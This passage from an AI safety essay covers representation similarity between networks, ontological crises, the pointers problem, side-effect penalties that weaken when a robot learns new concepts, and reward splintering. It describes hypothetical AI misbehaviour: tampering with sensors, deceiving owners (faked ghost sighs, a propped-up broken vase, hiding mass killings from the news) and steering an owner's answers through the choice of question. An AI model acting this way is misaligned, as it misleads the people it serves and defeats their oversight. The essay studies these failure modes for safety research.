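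Li and colleagues compared the predictors with a reference version that planned well. On most tasks, predictors with encoders from two other families, SigLIP and MAE, gained neighbour overlap with the reference during training. The predictor that used ResNet, an older type of encoder, stayed far from the reference. It also planned worst on four of the five tasks, with 26% success at pushing compared with the reference's 90%. It is therefore hard to tell whether the encoder's design or the predictor's poor planning explains the distance, although overlap didn't closely follow planning success in general.

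Learning to predict the same world seems to have created some new agreement between the predictors, beyond what they might have inherited from their encoders. Early in training, overlap was usually lower between predictors than between their encoders, but it then often rose again, and the predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders. The scores didn't rise steadily with longer training, however.

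Li and colleagues also joined layers from two predictors through a small trained network and tested whether the combination could still plan. For several pairs, it could, with little loss. One predictor can therefore use information from another after translation. But the connecting network can stretch or shrink distances, so the experiment doesn't show that the two predictors would agree on the size of a change.

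### Comparing models with people

Agreement between networks would help a designer more if people shared those concepts. To test this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. They then compared how the models arranged thousands of everyday objects. Models that often found the right word arranged them similarly, while weaker models differed from one another.

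Similarity between LLaMA3-70B's embeddings had a correlation of 0.776 with people's ratings of pairs of words, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method. Xu and colleagues also used choices in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out, much like SIRL's questions about robot movements. The model made the same choice 52% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A perfect score isn't possible because people don't always agree on such questions. The people had also seen pictures, whereas the model had only descriptions.

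This is good evidence that a network can learn much of how people group objects from text alone. It is weaker evidence about damage, because the test compared different objects, not the same object before and after someone broke it.

### The world or the training data?

Networks may agree because they learned from the same human records. People photograph and write about vases far more often than patterns of dust, so networks trained on those records would probably distinguish vases better than dust patterns, even if nothing in the physics of a room favoured vases. Koepke and colleagues say that we would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could also make them more alike.

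Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. The models' disagreement fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, as we would expect if each model were estimating the same thing from a limited sample. The result would fit whether the models were estimating a fact about the world or a habit of the people who wrote the text.

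In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) draw on Fodor to raise a related objection. If an internal state occurs both when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light, correlation alone doesn't determine what the state represents. They conclude that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. For example, two networks could agree perfectly because both had confused "intact" with "blue".

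Networks trained on data that people hadn't selected would help separate these explanations. The world models come closer to this because they learned from simulated actions. But each comparison used predictors trained in the same simulated environment, and their encoders had already learned from large collections of images.

### Same neighbours, opposite penalties

A penalty based on distance depends on more than which states are neighbours. Networks A and B gave every state the same eleven nearest neighbours, so we can use the distances from each network to penalise the two routes from the original room. The quick route breaks the vase and stirs two cells of dust, while the careful route stirs five cells.

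| Route | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 |

With network A, the robot gets a smaller penalty for breaking the vase than for going round it, and with network B it gets a larger one. Changing λ can't fix network A, because λ multiplies both distances and the quick route also earns more reward. A designer who compared the networks by neighbour overlap would see no difference.

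Bangachev and colleagues suggest why real networks might differ in this way. In their account, each object has a small set of attributes, and objects that share many attributes are close together in any good model. But models can give the same attribute different strengths, which changes the distances between objects. Training a network to match a bisimulation metric would give its distances a definite target, but that target comes from the reward.

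Agreement on broad categories could still help a designer find the objects in a room, such as the vase and the door, before asking the owner which ones matter. It helps less with detecting breakage, because a whole vase and a broken one may both belong to the category "vase". How far apart a network places them then depends on detail within the category, and Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models organise that detail differently.

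## What happens to a reward or penalty when the system's concepts change?

Two networks can assign different distances between a broken vase and a whole one, and so can one network before and after further training. Designers define rewards and penalties over the variables in a model of the world. A system that keeps learning may replace that model with a better one that lacks those variables, which leaves the reward or penalty undefined.

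*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

The programmers could instead define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same under any model. But the agent could then do well by tampering with a sensor, such as a thermometer. De Blanc therefore wanted goals to concern the outside world, and looked for a way to translate them from one model to the next.

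### Matching an old model to a new one

The method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the chance of moving between states after each action, and the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure is:

1. Look for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map that goes from old states to new ones.
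2. Check the maps against the effects of actions. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Check that translated states also give the right sensor readings.
4. Measure every mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
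5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. The best maps from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other location got 0, which seems correct.

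The result is less obvious for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, the same map would have given the new third location a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth location a utility of 1.

### When one state becomes two

Suppose our robot's old model has two states, "vase whole" with utility 1 and "vase broken" with utility 0. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or knock the vase, which breaks it. Its camera shows either an upright vase or shards. A software update then gives the robot a model in which a whole vase is either sound or cracked. A cracked vase leaks but looks the same on camera as a sound one.

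The best φ sends both "sound" and "cracked" to "whole". All the sensor readings then match, and so do the effects of knocking. Waiting causes the only mismatch. In the new model a sound vase stays sound, but a prediction that goes through the old model loses track of which kind of vase it was. If the map back turns "whole" into "sound" with probability p, the mismatch is

log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/(1 − p))

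which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2 bits.

So the score shows that the old model lacks a distinction. But the new utilities are 1 for a sound or cracked vase and 0 for a broken one. These suit an owner who keeps the vase as an ornament, while an owner who wants it for flowers would give the cracked vase 0. Both owners had the same utilities in the old model, so no method that uses only the two models and the old utilities can be right for both.

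*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a weaker rule for splitting an option. The option's old value should equal the average value the agent expects it to have after thinking about it in more detail. If a vase had a value of 1 and is equally likely to be sound or cracked, the rule allows values of 1 and 1 for the two cases, but also 1.5 and 0.5. The rule applies only to expectations beforehand, so the owner may still discover that a cracked vase is worth nothing, as long as the chance of discovering a higher value balanced that possibility.

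The matching method has a worse problem with things the robot can't observe. Suppose a vase is in a locked cupboard, where the robot can't see or affect it. "Whole" and "broken" then give the same sensor readings, and each state persists whatever the robot does. The method ignores the states' names, so a map that swaps the two fits as well as one that doesn't. The robot could therefore assign the utility of a whole vase to a broken one, even if its new model is an exact copy of the old one.

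### Caring about ghosts

Most of what people value can't be observed directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. We infer trees and other people from light and sound, but we care about their actual condition. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and never find out whether they are.

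A system that helps people therefore has to work out what, if anything, their latent variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. "Tree" is an easy case because trees share a pattern that other minds could find too. But people can also care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example.

Let X be the condition of the ghosts and u(X) how much the person values it. The person can't observe X, so they act on an estimate, the expected value E[u(X)]. Suppose they think the ghosts are probably happy on quiet evenings and probably unhappy on noisy ones. A system can preserve the estimate by keeping the house quiet, but also by playing recordings of contented sighs or hiding any evidence that there are no ghosts. Because there are no ghosts, a system that tries to preserve u(X) itself has no fact to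 preserve.

For a vase, it is easier to separate preserving what the owner expects from preserving what is true. If the robot breaks the vase and props up the front half, the owner across the room still expects it to be whole, but it isn't. Here the system should keep the vase whole, and it can. Wentworth's objection that TurnTrout's account of impact could encourage deception relies on the same distinction.

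Choosing a model is also difficult for the system. Using the person's model may lead to wrong predictions, but a better model may leave out the things the person values.

### Rebuilding concepts from needs

A concept such as "vase" can be translated into a new ontology in several ways, with different consequences for the owner, as in the case of the cracked vase. So it isn't enough to say that such concepts keep their meaning and "just get translated", as one commenter on TurnTrout's essay argued in denying that there is a crisis.

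Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) offers a way to choose among them. On this view, people form concepts as tools for meeting their underlying needs, so when a concept stops working they can go back to those needs and build a new one. Sotala's example is land ownership. American law traditionally held that a landowner also controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody had much reason to say how far up that went until there were aircraft, which an owner with such a right could have forbidden to fly over.

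Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed reasonable because it took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A record of people's preferences, such as "ownership should extend indefinitely upwards", wouldn't lead to that decision, because it leaves out their reasons. Copying the old value to every new state would also give the wrong result, because the old concept of trespass ignored height. A plane at 10,000 metres would count as a trespasser, just like a person in the garden.

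The difficulty is that people can come to value a means for its own sake. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal once they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic ones, which people keep regardless. Suppose a family first valued a vase because it held flowers, and three generations later loves the vase itself. A system that considered only the original need might replace the vase with a plastic jug.

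In the comments on TurnTrout's essay, Sotala acknowledged this complication but suspected that a fixed core of basic desires might lie underneath. Sotala thought that this core consists of feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, which most changes of ontology don't change. That would give the rebuilding a stable starting point, as when an athlete who can no longer compete may eventually build a different identity. But a system that aimed at the feeling of being loved could produce it by deception, which is also the problem with preserving the ghost lover's estimate. Wentworth's point that people want others to *be* happy, not just seem happy, also applies.

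### A penalty that weakens by itself

Side-effect measures are vulnerable to all of these problems because they depend on a description of the state, and an advanced system may revise that description for itself, as Lindner and colleagues warned.

Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking the vase was 0.5 when the state description included only the vase and the door, but 0.1 when it also included nine arrangements of shards. A designer chose those descriptions, but the robot could instead start with the simpler one and learn to distinguish the shards because that helps it avoid punctures.

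Say the designer had set the penalty strength λ to 1, and applies the penalty once, on arrival.

| Robot's description | Quick route, through the vase | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| Vase and door | 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Also nine arrangements of shards | 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71 | 0.66 |

After learning about shards, the robot drives through the vase, even though nobody has changed its task, its reward or λ, and it understands broken vases better than before. A designer who tested the robot before it learned about shards would have found nothing wrong.

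### Fixing the features

The simplest response is to stop the system from changing its description of the world. *Ontology identification*, an essay on this problem, shows how this can fail badly, using the example of a system that tries to make as much diamond as possible. The programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and allow the system only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms.

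When the system sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

A household robot with fixed features would more likely just predict badly. That would also make it less safe because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a system has to foresee side effects to avoid them. The designer could freeze only the features in the penalty and let the rest of the model improve. But that would require a translation from the new model to the old features, to determine whether "vase whole" is true.

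### Translating them

Translation would fix the penalty in the table. If the robot converts each detailed state back into the old terms before it counts what is out of reach, breaking the vase scores 0.5 again, however many kinds of shards the robot can distinguish.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggests building the translation in from the start. The designer defines the reward on one permanent, loosely specified model, and the system considers only hypotheses that come with a map into that model. The system can then learn a great deal without losing its reward. But two states that map to the same state in the permanent model always get the same reward, so a cracked vase would still count as a sound one if the model doesn't distinguish them.

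*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that a richer model can express a person's values if a linear map turns the model's features into the person's, so that each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the model's. The map has to work both for what actually happens and for what the person believes on seeing it. For example, a robot may have separate features for "whole blue vase" and "whole green vase". Adding them gives the owner's feature "whole vase", so the robot can represent an owner who values both equally.

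The drawback is that the robot can also represent an owner who values only blue vases. Lang and Forré prove that moving to the richer model never reduces the ambiguity left by a person's feedback, and may increase it. In one of their examples, a hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the person doesn't care which way round the grid is. Feedback is enough to identify the reward if the designer builds this indifference into the system, but not if the system allows every reward its features can express.

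The guarantee that natural latents translate between agents rarely applies here, since a new model usually predicts better than the old one.

Some translations also require a decision about values. *Ontology identification* asks whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, should count towards the amount of diamond. The old definition does not settle this. The essay compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. A formula that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question without anyone having considered it.

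### Asking again

The remaining response is to consult people again when the old terms become unclear. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has positive expected utility. An owner who has learned to distinguish sound vases from cracked ones can choose between them, and can expect to do better. But their comparison leaves out the time this takes, and a robot that asked about every new distinction would soon exhaust its owner.

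The robot therefore needs to recognise which distinctions matter. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high side-effect penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. That fails if the new features have shrunk the penalty, as in the table, because the robot would then not ask for feedback.

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a test that looks for disagreement between rewards instead. The system lists rewards r that fit its training data, gives each a weight f(r), and calculates m(r), the best score it could expect if it pursued r alone. It then computes

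sum of f(r) × m(r) − m(sum of f(r) × r)

which is large when no single plan does well under all the candidates. Suppose every whole vase in training both looked good and held water, so "looks good" and "holds water" fit equally well and get a weight of 1/2 each. A shelf is now collapsing, and the robot can save either a handsome vase that leaks or an ugly one that doesn't. Under each reward the best score is 1, but either choice scores only 0.5 on the mixture. The gap is 0.5, so the robot should ask. If it could save a handsome vase that held water, the gap would be 0 and it could carry on.

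If there is no time to ask, the essay recommends caution, such as favouring plans that do tolerably well under every candidate reward. This can make the robot needlessly cautious, and it doesn't help with the collapsing shelf, where each choice scores 0 under one of the rewards.

People may lack the concepts they need to answer a question. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of asking someone from before modern science about genetic engineering. People also judge only what they notice. If a system shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they reject those in which mass graves appear in the news, it may learn to keep mass killings out of the news rather than prevent them.

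A system that can predict the answers has even more influence over them. The owner might say yes to "Shall I save your beautiful vase?" and no to "Shall I save the vase that leaks?", so the robot can choose its own reward by choosing the question. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests having people label examples of manipulative questions so the system can avoid similar ones. But a sufficiently capable system could predict and steer those labels too. At that point, the essay would let the system use its own judgment to extend the reward, perhaps with added caution, so designers would have to teach it what they can before then.
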